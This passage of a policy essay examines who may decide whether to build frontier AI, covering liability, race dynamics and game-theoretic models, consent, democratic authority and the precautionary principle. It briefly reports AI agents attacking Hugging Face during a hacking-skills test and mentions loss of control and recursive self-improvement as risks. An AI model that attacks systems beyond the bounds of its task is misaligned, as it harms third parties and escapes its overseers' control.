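*Permissionless innovation* is the principle that people should be free to try new technology without asking permission, and that the law should deal with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a leading advocate. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, he credited this approach with making the United States the world leader in computing and digital commerce, and urged Congress to "work the same magic" for AI.

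The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave similar advice to the Congress elected in November 2026. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) recommended light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation, and noted that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. He also warned in the *Washington Examiner* that rigid rules could stifle AI before anyone fully understood its benefits.

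An article in Tech Policy Press argues that letting companies experiment freely is probably the best way to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits. This is plausible for most products, because users find the faults and the company fixes them. But the argument is a poor guide to irreversible steps, and nothing that went wrong with the early internet threatened everyone alive.

People can also accept the argument for the uses of AI but reject it for the most powerful models. Amodei takes roughly this position. He wants faster approval of medicines that AI helps discover, since approval now typically takes seven to eight years, but stricter control of the models themselves.

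### Liability and markets

A company that can develop a technology without permission may still have to pay for the harm it causes. In theory, this liability should make the company careful even if no regulator understands the technology. The company knows what each precaution would cost and how much it would reduce the risk, so if it expects to pay for every accident, it will take every precaution that is worth its cost. Customers and employees add to the pressure, because they can leave a company they think is reckless.

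But suppose a precaution costs $20 billion and lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, the precaution is worth $1 trillion to the world. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so the precaution is worth only $10 billion to its shareholders, and they save money by doing without it. If the disaster would kill everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the company no further reason to take the precaution.

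Liability might still help if small accidents came first and made companies more careful. But courts base damages on the harm done, not on the harm narrowly avoided. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable group with similar motives could have caused a catastrophe. A court could have awarded damages only for the minimal harm that occurred.

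Amodei now wants regulation in addition to liability. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agreed, calling liability vital but insufficient because "the incentives do not line up".

### Abuse by the state

Taking the decision away from companies usually means giving some of it to a government, which could also misuse AI. Amodei gives the example of an army of drones that obeys an unlawful order which human soldiers might have refused. A government could also use AI to infer the most private details of every citizen's life from available data. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei's plans discuss aligning AI at length but not aligning the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also expected the largest companies to write the rules and use them to shut out competitors.

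These are good arguments against giving one government full control, but a power to block dangerous models is much narrower. A regulator that can only block models cannot use them to build an army, though it could favour the government's friends by approving their models. Amodei would therefore limit the power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research) and add safeguards against favouritism.

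Leaving the decision with companies does not keep AI away from governments either, since a government can buy the technology or demand it. Companies have also abused power. Amodei mentions the East India Company, which took on some functions of a state, and concludes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. The checks he proposes on companies include structures such as Anthropic's trust, but Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

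### Why Amodei builds AI

Amodei trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually do more for medicine than anything else. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

In November 2026 Amodei gave three reasons for not stopping: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

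The benefits of advanced AI are a reason for somebody to build it at some point, but not necessarily for one company to train its next model now. On safety, Mowshowitz complained that Amodei explains neither why he is confident nor why he would notice if he were wrong. Much of the case for leaving the decision to developers therefore depends on the first reason, that somebody worse would build advanced AI instead.

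### When entering the race lowers the risk

Suppose that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever a careful developer does. Let s be the careful developer's chance of being first if it enters the race. Let rA be the risk of a catastrophe if it wins, and rB the risk if a rival wins. One more competitor may also make everyone hurry, which adds a further risk d. If the careful developer stays out, the total risk is rB. If it enters, the total risk is:

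s × rA + (1 − s) × rB + d

Entering therefore lowers the risk only if:

s(rB − rA) > d

With s = 0.3, rB = 20% and rA = 10%, the left side is 3 percentage points, so entering helps only if the faster race adds less than 3 points of risk. If the careful developer's risk were 18%, that threshold would fall to 0.6 points.

The condition depends only on the difference between the two risks, not on their size. A developer with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe would meet it if its rival's chance were 60%. The condition also assumes that somebody will certainly build the technology. If a company's withdrawal persuaded others to wait, or gave a government the confidence to stop them, the risk without the company would be lower than rB.

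Amodei's own argument depends less on Anthropic winning a race. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic sets an example that other companies follow, and he denies that it is rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in that practice.

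If this influence lowers the rivals' risk by u, the benefit of entering becomes s(rB − rA) + (1 − s)u. With the earlier figures and u = 2 points, the benefit rises from 3 points to 4.4. But Amodei also admits that leading the industry speeds it up, so the same success increases d. His strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason to follow instead of leading.

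Any competitor can make the same calculation in its own favour. Suppose five companies are equally likely to win, and each has a true risk of 15% but believes that its own risk is 10% and the others' is 20%. Each company after the first adds 1 point of risk by speeding up the race, but expects its greater care to lower the risk by at least 2 points. All five therefore enter, and the risk rises from 15% to 19%. The companies are all acting in good faith, and better evidence about their relative safety would correct their mistake.

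### How close the competitors are

The sizes of s and rB depend on who would replace the careful developer. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei counted three to five American companies and one Chinese company that could build models at or near the frontier. He estimates that the leading American companies are now at most a few months apart, so if one withdrew, another American company would probably take its place.

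This weakens the argument about authoritarian rivals. Suppose a careful company has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% risk. If it withdrew, 25 points of that chance would pass to American companies with a 12% risk, and 5 points to a Chinese company with a 20% risk. Its entry would therefore lower the risk by only 1 point, before counting the effect of a faster race. It would lower the risk by 3 points if every rival had a 20% risk.

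Estimates of how far China trails the AI frontier vary. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and by between four and 14 months. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap had "effectively closed", since Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at about 3% on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 9% in May (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026).

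The longer estimates come from other tests. Inc. Russia (2026) reported that in April the American standards agency NIST judged a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to be about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap in late November at three to six months and thought it might grow to nine.

These findings are compatible, because gaining a few points on a benchmark can take months. Time is the more useful measure for the race argument, since it shows how long a company could wait before a rival overtook it. A six-week delay uses up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. However, when companies release their models' weights for anyone to download, many more people get nearly the same capabilities. Epoch AI found that the best of these open models had lagged the best closed ones by only four months on average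 since January 2026.

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down, but only by as much as their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If every lead seems too small, then by Amodei's reasoning the companies can never slow down.

It is also uncertain how bad it would be for China to get ahead. Amodei wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". He has compared a country three years behind a rival with powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. The measured gaps are much shorter, though a short lead could become decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly.

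In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but called the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asked how a slightly better model would bring military domination, and why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to decide everything.

### A model of the race

The added risk d is the hardest part of the condition to estimate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how it can arise in a model where n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − q wins. Its AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster.

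Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all of them choose the same q. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth qe to it, so the expected benefit is εqe/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when:

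q = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. The table gives the chance of disaster, which is 1 − q in this case, for μ = 1. The other two rows follow from the formulas Armstrong and colleagues derived for teams that know more.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
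| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and greater enmity between them both increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does knowing more about each other's progress, because teams that know they are nearly tied have a strong reason to cut corners. Public benchmarks now give AI companies much of that information.

The figures are high because μ = 1 lets a team gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by having the greatest possible capability. Under that assumption, with e = 1 and no information, a fifth team raises the risk from 75% to 80%, an increase larger than the 3-point benefit in the earlier example. With μ = 5, the same five teams would choose complete safety and the fifth would add no risk. More teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only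 its own capability. With μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

In the model, all teams care equally about safety, so it cannot show whether a careful newcomer would help. But it suggests that the newcomer should join an existing team if possible. Armstrong and colleagues thought that merging teams was the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and that building trust would reduce the enmity between them.

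### Whether competitors can slow down together

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questioned whether the competitors are in the kind of race that would make a halt infeasible. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a game in which two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. But if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose their 10 units. The table shows one player's expected result.

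| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Player builds | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by matching its rival, whether the rival builds or holds back. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start building. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side does better by building regardless of what the other does.

With these payoffs, building alone is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 45%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up, and that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the project. If each player loses 100 units in a disaster instead of 10, the threshold falls to about 8%. Anyone who accepts Hinton's or Hubinger's estimate of the risk from AI should then prefer to hold back as long as the rival does.

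She also gave many examples of valuable technologies that countries have slowed down out of caution, including human cloning, genetic modification and nuclear power. Some of this restraint spread without a treaty, because countries had similar worries or followed one another's example. Her examples show that countries do not always follow economic incentives. They are weaker evidence about AI, since cloning would not give a country a quick military advantage over its rivals. Restraint can also do harm. The United States banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

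Developers' behaviour has since moved somewhat in Grace's direction. In January 2026 Amodei still thought even a substantial slowdown was untenable, but by November he was delaying a model and asking Congress for a speed limit.

Grace also argued that if China is the only reason the United States won't accept limits, then China could propose them and expect the United States to agree, and the same is true in reverse. The two governments have at least been setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents since September 2026.

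Agreement is harder to reach if the two sides estimate the risk differently. Suppose each side would lose 100 units in a disaster, and one government puts the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 15%. The first expects to gain by building alone, so it builds. The second would have preferred a truce, but once its rival is building, it does better by building too. The more optimistic government has decided for both, so persuading it that the risk is higher would do more for a truce than any further warning to the other.

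## Consent and legitimate authority over a risk to everyone

A developer who judged the risk of AI perfectly might still have no right to take it on everyone else's behalf. A Daily Maverick column quoted Tristan Harris on the "six people" deciding for eight billion, and reported his claim that leaders of AI companies see a 20% chance of human extinction and are willing to take that bet. "Did they ask us?" he said. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a 2026 summit in Delhi that AI's future cannot be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".

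Written out in full, the complaint is an argument:

1. Building much more capable AI imposes a serious risk of death on other people.
2. Nobody may impose such a risk without the consent of those people, or permission from a body entitled to decide for them.
3. A private developer has neither.
4. A private developer may therefore not go ahead on its own judgement.

The conclusion is only that the developer is the wrong one to decide whether to build AI, not that AI must never be built. Anyone who defends the developer's right to decide has to reject at least one of the first three claims.

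### Whether developers impose a serious risk

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction from AI within ten years, or about 1% a year. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, roughly 1 in 9,000 of the population. On this estimate, AI is about ninety times as likely as traffic to kill an American in a given year. Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk of superintelligence, would reject Hubinger's estimate.

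A developer's low estimate of the risk should not remove its duty to ask others. If it did, the most optimistic developer would have the least duty to ask, which is the unilateralist's curse again. People who disagree with the estimate also have the most reason to want a say.

A developer also has a weak defence if it denies imposing the risk only because a rival would build the same system anyway. If two factories are each about to poison a town's water, neither owner can justify doing so by pointing to the other. The defence is stronger if the developer's entry really makes a catastrophe less likely, as proponents of the race argument claim. People might well agree to its entry in that case, which is a reason to ask for their consent.

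### Risks that people impose without asking

The second claim looks too strong, since everyone imposes small risks on strangers. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how low the probability of harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates a person's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains why the two obvious answers fail. If people have a right against any increase in their risk of death, nobody may drive through a town where others live. If the right lapses below some probability, such as one in a million, somebody has to justify that number. Nozick doubted that a tradition that counts stealing a penny as a rights violation could justify one. It sets no minimum size for harms, so it has no obvious basis for a minimum probability.

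Requiring everyone's actual consent does no better. Hansson (2004) pointed out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that this would create "a society of stalemates", in which you could forbid me to drive in your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal.

Hansson kept the idea that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, but argued that a fair exchange of risks can override it. A driver endangers other people, but they may endanger him in the same way, and all of them gain from being able to drive. People also exchange different risks. A woman may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while a stranger lives near the factory that makes the things she does buy. Hansson would allow a risk if it is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

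He added that the system must be equitable, because otherwise a society could give all its dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside it. The chapter on fair exchange in his later book, *The Ethics of Risk*, covers both justice and equal influence.

The table applies several of the rules Hansson considered to driving, and then to frontier AI, which he did not discuss.

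| A risk is acceptable if | Driving | Building frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| total benefits outweigh total risks | Yes | Depends on the estimates |
| each exposed person gains more than she risks | No, since most drivers do nothing for her | Depends on the person |
| people run the same risk for one another and all gain | Yes | No, since few people could impose a similar risk in return |
| it is part of an equitable system that works to her advantage | Yes, if the roads are reasonably safe | Hard to show at present |

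Frontier AI currently fails the last test, mainly because developers alone decide how much danger everyone should accept in exchange for the benefits. It might pass if the law guaranteed people a share of the gains and a say over the risk. Hansson's account therefore permits driving but does not permit developers to set the risk alone, and the second claim can be narrowed to large risks of death outside a fair exchange.

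Steigleder argues in *Risk and Rights* that rights do not need this supplement, because an ethics based on rights can already separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

### Whether expected benefits can replace consent

Hansson thought that a rational manager could reject the option with fewer expected deaths if it was unfair to someone and infringed his rights. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas leads to 10, so expected value favours sending him. A developer might use the same kind of reasoning to argue that the expected benefits of AI are so large that consent is unnecessary.

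He also questioned how far expected value can guide a single decision. If compulsory seat belts reduce expected road deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will die each year, because good and bad luck even out over many accidents. Luck cannot even out in this way for nuclear war or human extinction, because neither would be repeated many times. This objection weakens the case for expected value but does not refute it, because other defences of it rely on consistency between choices and do not need repetition.

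Nick Bostrom, who helped describe the unilateralist's curse, has argued that a high risk may be worth taking. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He counts only the interests of people already alive, who will all eventually die without better medicine. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises their average life expectancy as long as the risk of catastrophe is below about 97%, though he does not claim that such a high risk is acceptable.

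Suppose a person has y years left without superintelligence and would gain g years if it went well, but would die at once if it went badly. Launching it raises her expected years of life only if the risk of its going badly is below g / (y + g). The table shows this break-even risk for invented figures.

| Years left without superintelligence | Break-even risk if success adds 10 years | Break-even risk if success adds 200 years |
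|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14% | 77% |
| 30 | 25% | 87% |
| 8 | 56% | 96% |

With a 30% risk of death and a gain of ten years, the person with eight years left should accept and the other two should refuse. Bostrom's surgery analogy is therefore incomplete, because a surgeon asks each patient separately, and one patient's operation does not kill another who declined. Superintelligence would put all eight billion people at risk together, even though they want different things.

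People also care about more than their own years of life. An 80-year-old may refuse the gamble for the sake of her grandchildren. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that its moral standpoint is correct. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the case for moving fast "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. He is 58, and wrote that his chance of living to 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anyone else.

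### Imagined consent

Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient because they assume that she would agree, but this justification holds only while she cannot answer. A developer cannot rely on the similar claim that people would accept the risk if they understood the benefits, because most people can be asked.

Political philosophers use imagined consent differently, to find principles nobody could fairly reject. John Rawls asked what society people would choose if they did not know which position they would occupy in it. He thought they would choose the one whose worst position was as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi used almost the same thought experiment, but assumed people would know their odds of occupying each position. If a fifth of the population were migrant workers, each person would expect a 20% chance of becoming one. Harsanyi concluded they would choose the society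 with the highest expected benefit.

If we apply the same reasoning to AI, Harsanyi's imagined people would add up the benefits and risks much as Bostrom does, while Rawls's would probably refuse a gamble that could kill them all. Hansson argued more generally that when imagined people agree only because they all use the same decision rule, the rule has settled the question and their consent adds nothing.

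Other contract theorists ask whether a risk can be justified to each person separately. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* distinguishes routine risky activities from one-off, large-scale impositions of risk, such as mass vaccination. A vaccine with a small risk is easy to justify to every child if it makes each child more likely to survive. But in the table above, superintelligence improves some people's prospects and worsens others', so a developer could not give everyone the same justification.

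### People who do not exist yet

Future people cannot consent, and most of the usual substitutes for consent work badly for them. If AI caused extinction, they would never exist, so it is unclear whether the developer would have wronged any of them. Arguments from consent therefore apply mainly to people now alive. Those who think extinction is terrible because it would prevent billions of future lives need a different argument.

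The position is clearer for disasters that humanity survives. People born under a permanent tyranny would exist and could fairly complain about the decision that led to it. Future people could also fairly complain if excessive caution had denied them a cure. Someone could represent them when the decision is made, but would have to guess which complaint they would make.

Even a vote of everyone alive would not solve this problem. A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper noted that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and care relatively little about people in other countries.

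### Whether developers already have permission

A developer could reject the third claim by saying it already has permission, since it obeys the law and elected governments could have banned its work but did not. Some governments have considered the matter and chosen light rules, which is a kind of decision. Yet a government's failure to act is weak evidence that it approves, especially when legislators disagree or learn about a danger late. A national government also has no authority to accept a risk of death on behalf of people in other countries.

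The question of legitimate authority applies to companies as well as states. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) discusses automated systems that decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. It argues that such power needs justifying whether a government or a private firm exercises it, because either can shape people's lives. The right way to justify it depends on the kind of power and on how burdensome the method is. A light procedure may therefore be enough for a system that recommends films, but a risk of killing everyone would call for one of the most demanding procedures, even if it were slow and expensive.

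### Who would have to agree

Medieval lawyers had a maxim that what touches all must be approved by all. Its modern descendant, the *all-affected principle*, holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes the intuition behind it, which is that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives because otherwise they are subject to forces they can barely control. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, observe that its attraction is its simplicity. But it conflicts with how democracies work, since they normally give votes to the citizens of a territory, and deeply affected outsiders have no democratic means of influence.

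The principle is hard to apply because, as *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* by Goodin argues, it is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends on who votes. If a town votes against building a dam, the people downstream are unaffected, but they would have been affected if the vote had gone the other way. Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which can mean nearly everyone in the world on nearly every question. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepted that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who gets a vote, though there would still be limits on what they could vote about.

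For most decisions, it is hard to determine who could be affected, which is a strong objection to the principle that everyone affected should have a say. The objection is not strong for extinction, because everyone alive could clearly be affected. It is harder to settle who should have a say in lesser decisions about AI. A change to a popular chatbot affects hundreds of millions of users, but few people would want a world vote on it.

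Some theorists prefer the *all-subjected principle*, which gives a vote only to people who would have to obey a decision. An American law on training AI models binds companies in the United States, so only Americans would vote on it. The principle suits ordinary legislation, but here it would exclude a Kenyan farmer who would also die if the law were too weak.

It is also unclear whether everyone should have an equal vote. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss giving people more weight the more a decision affects them. They also discuss a scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca that gives everyone the same amount of voting power to divide among decisions as they choose. The risk of extinction seems to favour equal votes, since everyone's life is at stake. But if votes were weighted by remaining years of life, someone with 60 years left would count more than seven times as much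 as someone with eight.

No institution can currently hold a world vote, so the practical candidates are governments. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so if three quarters of Americans approved a risky step, they would make up about 3% of humanity. Amodei told CBS in September 2026 that he would accept oversight by a combination of elected governments. This would be broader than a national decision, but it would still exclude China and many other countries. A treaty that most national legislatures ratified would come closer to the all-affected principle, even though many of those legislatures do not represent their people well.

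### Whether a majority should decide

Voters may choose badly. The jury theorem described earlier also works in reverse. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger electorate is more likely to choose wrongly. If 1,001 people each had a 45% chance of judging a step correctly, the majority would be right less than once in a thousand votes. This calculation assumes that voters err independently, which is unlikely in a national electorate, but a widely shared misunderstanding would be just as harmful.

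The alternative is to let experts decide, which philosophers call *epistocracy*. It has the same problem as the case for developers' discretion, because technical knowledge does not settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) asked who should choose the values that AI systems follow. They separate the claim that democracy produces better results from the claim that it prevents illegitimate power, and conclude that neither experts nor a purely democratic process may be enough alone. In a paper that Stone summarised, the philosopher Sean Donahue argues that rule by the knowledgeable would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally good together.

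Majorities can also treat minorities unfairly. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns against a kind of democracy that takes the majority's values to be the true ones and pushes everyone else to go along. If 60% of people voted to accept a risk of extinction, the other 40% would face it without their consent. Requiring a larger majority for an irreversible step reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

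A ban would also impose on a minority, since a dying patient who would gladly accept a 50% risk would lose her chance of a cure. The 40% could complain that others endangered their lives, whereas she could complain only that others stopped a company from developing something that might have saved hers. People who think killing is worse than failing to save will give the first complaint much more weight, but those who judge only by outcomes, as Bostrom does in his calculation, will not.

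Democratic permission is weaker than consent and is justified differently, by giving each person an equal part in a decision that has to be the same for everyone. It is better when voters are informed, for example by a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence and make recommendations. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried something similar for genetic research in the 1970s.

### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

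AI companies often say they are democratising AI, but they usually don't offer anyone a vote. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four meanings of the phrase.

| What becomes more widely shared | Example | Does it let the public decide whether to build? |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Microsoft's plan to put AI into every application | No |
| Development | More than 1,000 volunteers building the language model BLOOM | No |
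| Profits | A company's promise to give away part of any enormous profits | No |
| Governance | A public decision to license or restrict a dangerous model | Yes, if the decision is binding |

These aims can conflict. If the public wants to restrict access to a model, democratic governance will limit how many people can use or develop it. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, which leaked to the public within about a week. A later vote cannot undo such a leak. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance has the principal role, because it is how people decide how far to pursue the other three aims. An essay in New Global Politics' *Democratizing AI* similarly argues that wider access at best partly realises democracy, whose core is a fair and equal way of making collective decisions.

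Public ownership mainly affects who receives the profits, unless it also brings control. In 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced work on a plan to put half of the largest AI firms into public ownership. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) replied that public ownership alone would not stop elites from keeping control of the technology.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) gives five objections to the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI in *Against “Democratizing AI”*. He argues that the call rests on weak grounds, because AI does not raise the kind of demand for legitimacy that would require such participation. He also argues that participation duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, can be morally short-sighted, and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate the call. He would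 prefer to make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

Most of these objections apply to detailed public involvement in many decisions, such as the design of a hiring tool. They have less force against asking the public once whether to accept a risk of extinction. The claim about legitimacy is also hard to extend to a danger that nobody can avoid. But Himmelreich's remedy suits the consent argument quite well, since a regulator that answers to an elected legislature could give or refuse permission without a referendum on every model. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight arguments against democratising AI that they consider plausible but mistaken.

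### Asking how to build, but not whether

Some developers have consulted the public directly. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI to follow. OpenAI ran a similar programme, Democratic Inputs to AI. These exercises can reveal values that a company's staff have overlooked, but the company chooses the questions and is free to ignore the answers.

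In November 2026 the newsletter Obsolete criticised them as "dressed up 'market research'" that asks people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. The criticism followed an Axios report that a common view inside Anthropic favoured surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held this view, and said he had constantly written that AI must be governed by "legitimate democratic processes". Obsolete replied that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build the technology, and that Amodei had made that choice for everyone else.

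It then asked Amodei whether any country's public would vote to build a general substitute for human labour. It also asked whether a citizens' assembly or referendum would ever permit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. Amodei had not replied when the newsletter was published.

His earlier statements partly answer this. In February he suggested that representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, but said he would not arrange this yet because legislation is so slow. In September he wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which concerns its use more than its creation. He told CBS that joint oversight by elected governments would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2027, so on his timetable the oversight might come too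 late.

Obsolete's criticism leaves out Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous models, a power that would be binding, unlike a consultation. But that power would not let the public decide that companies should stop pursuing superintelligence altogether, so the newsletter's main point still holds. Its prediction that no public would vote for the technology is much less well supported, because nobody has held such a vote and the result would depend heavily on the benefits and risks voters expected.

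### What the public says

Opinion polls are the closest thing to an answer so far. After the American elections of November 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules for AI even if this slows development. He also reported that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

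Wiblin favours a slowdown, and he did not name the pollsters or give their sample sizes. Chance is unlikely to explain majorities this large, since the usual margin of error on a figure of 80% is about 2.5 points in a random sample of 1,000 people. The wording of the questions matters more than sampling error. The question about safety rules mentions a drawback, so the answers are more informative than simple approval of safety. But people who want to keep the rules may still want companies to build superintelligence, and people who find the pace too fast may want to slow development without stopping it.

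The answers count against any claim that Americans have silently consented to the present pace of AI development. They are weaker evidence that voters would insist on changing it, since Wiblin thought AI was perhaps only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voters' backlash. The answers also come from only one country.

In October 2025, a public Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The first condition concerns whether experts judge the danger correctly. The second concerns who is entitled to accept the danger, so the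 prohibition would remain until the public agreed, even if every scientist thought superintelligence safe.

The wording does not specify which public must agree or how large a majority is enough. The signatures do not settle either question, because people who opposed the statement had no reason to sign it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and proposes a treaty to enforce a halt. By the paper's own account, the treaty would give up some benefits of AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. Governments that adopted it would be accepting these drawbacks for people who might prefer to take the risk of superintelligence, so they would need public support for the ban too.

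## What precaution requires

Even a body with every right to decide for humanity would need a rule for cases where scientists disagree about the danger. The best-known candidate is the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules based on the idea that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse failing to guard against serious harm. Some versions go no further than this, while others would stop most new technologies.

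### Three versions

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a mild version of the precautionary principle. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental damage. A government can still decide that a measure costs too much or that the threat is not serious.

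The *Wingspread Statement* of 1998 goes further. It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the *burden of proof* on the proponent of an activity. The burden of proof determines whether, before a step goes ahead, its proponents must show that it is safe or its opponents must show that it is dangerous.

The statement sets no minimum for the harm and no limit on the cost of preventing it. Read literally, it would require measures against a factory with a 1 in 50 chance of causing $1 million of damage, even if the factory would bring $10 million in benefits. It also leaves open how much proof is enough. *We support the precautionary principle* (2001), by the American environmental group the Sierra Club, calls for proof of "harmlessness", which nobody could supply for a car or a kitchen knife.

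The strong version of precaution forbids any step that nobody has shown to be safe. The UN's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) applies it to activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature. Under the charter, "the activities should not proceed" if people do not fully understand the possible harm, and ecologists rarely understand it fully.

A frontier developer might want to train a much more capable model that could speed up cures for common diseases. Experts might put the chance that it causes a permanent worldwide disaster anywhere between 0.1% and 20%. Under the Rio wording, a government could not refuse to require affordable safety tests merely because the experts disagree, but it could let the training go ahead. Under the Wingspread wording, the developer would have to make the case for training. Under the strong version, training would have to wait until somebody had shown it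 to be safe. The Statement on Superintelligence, described in the previous section, comes close to the strong version for one technology.

### Sunstein's objection

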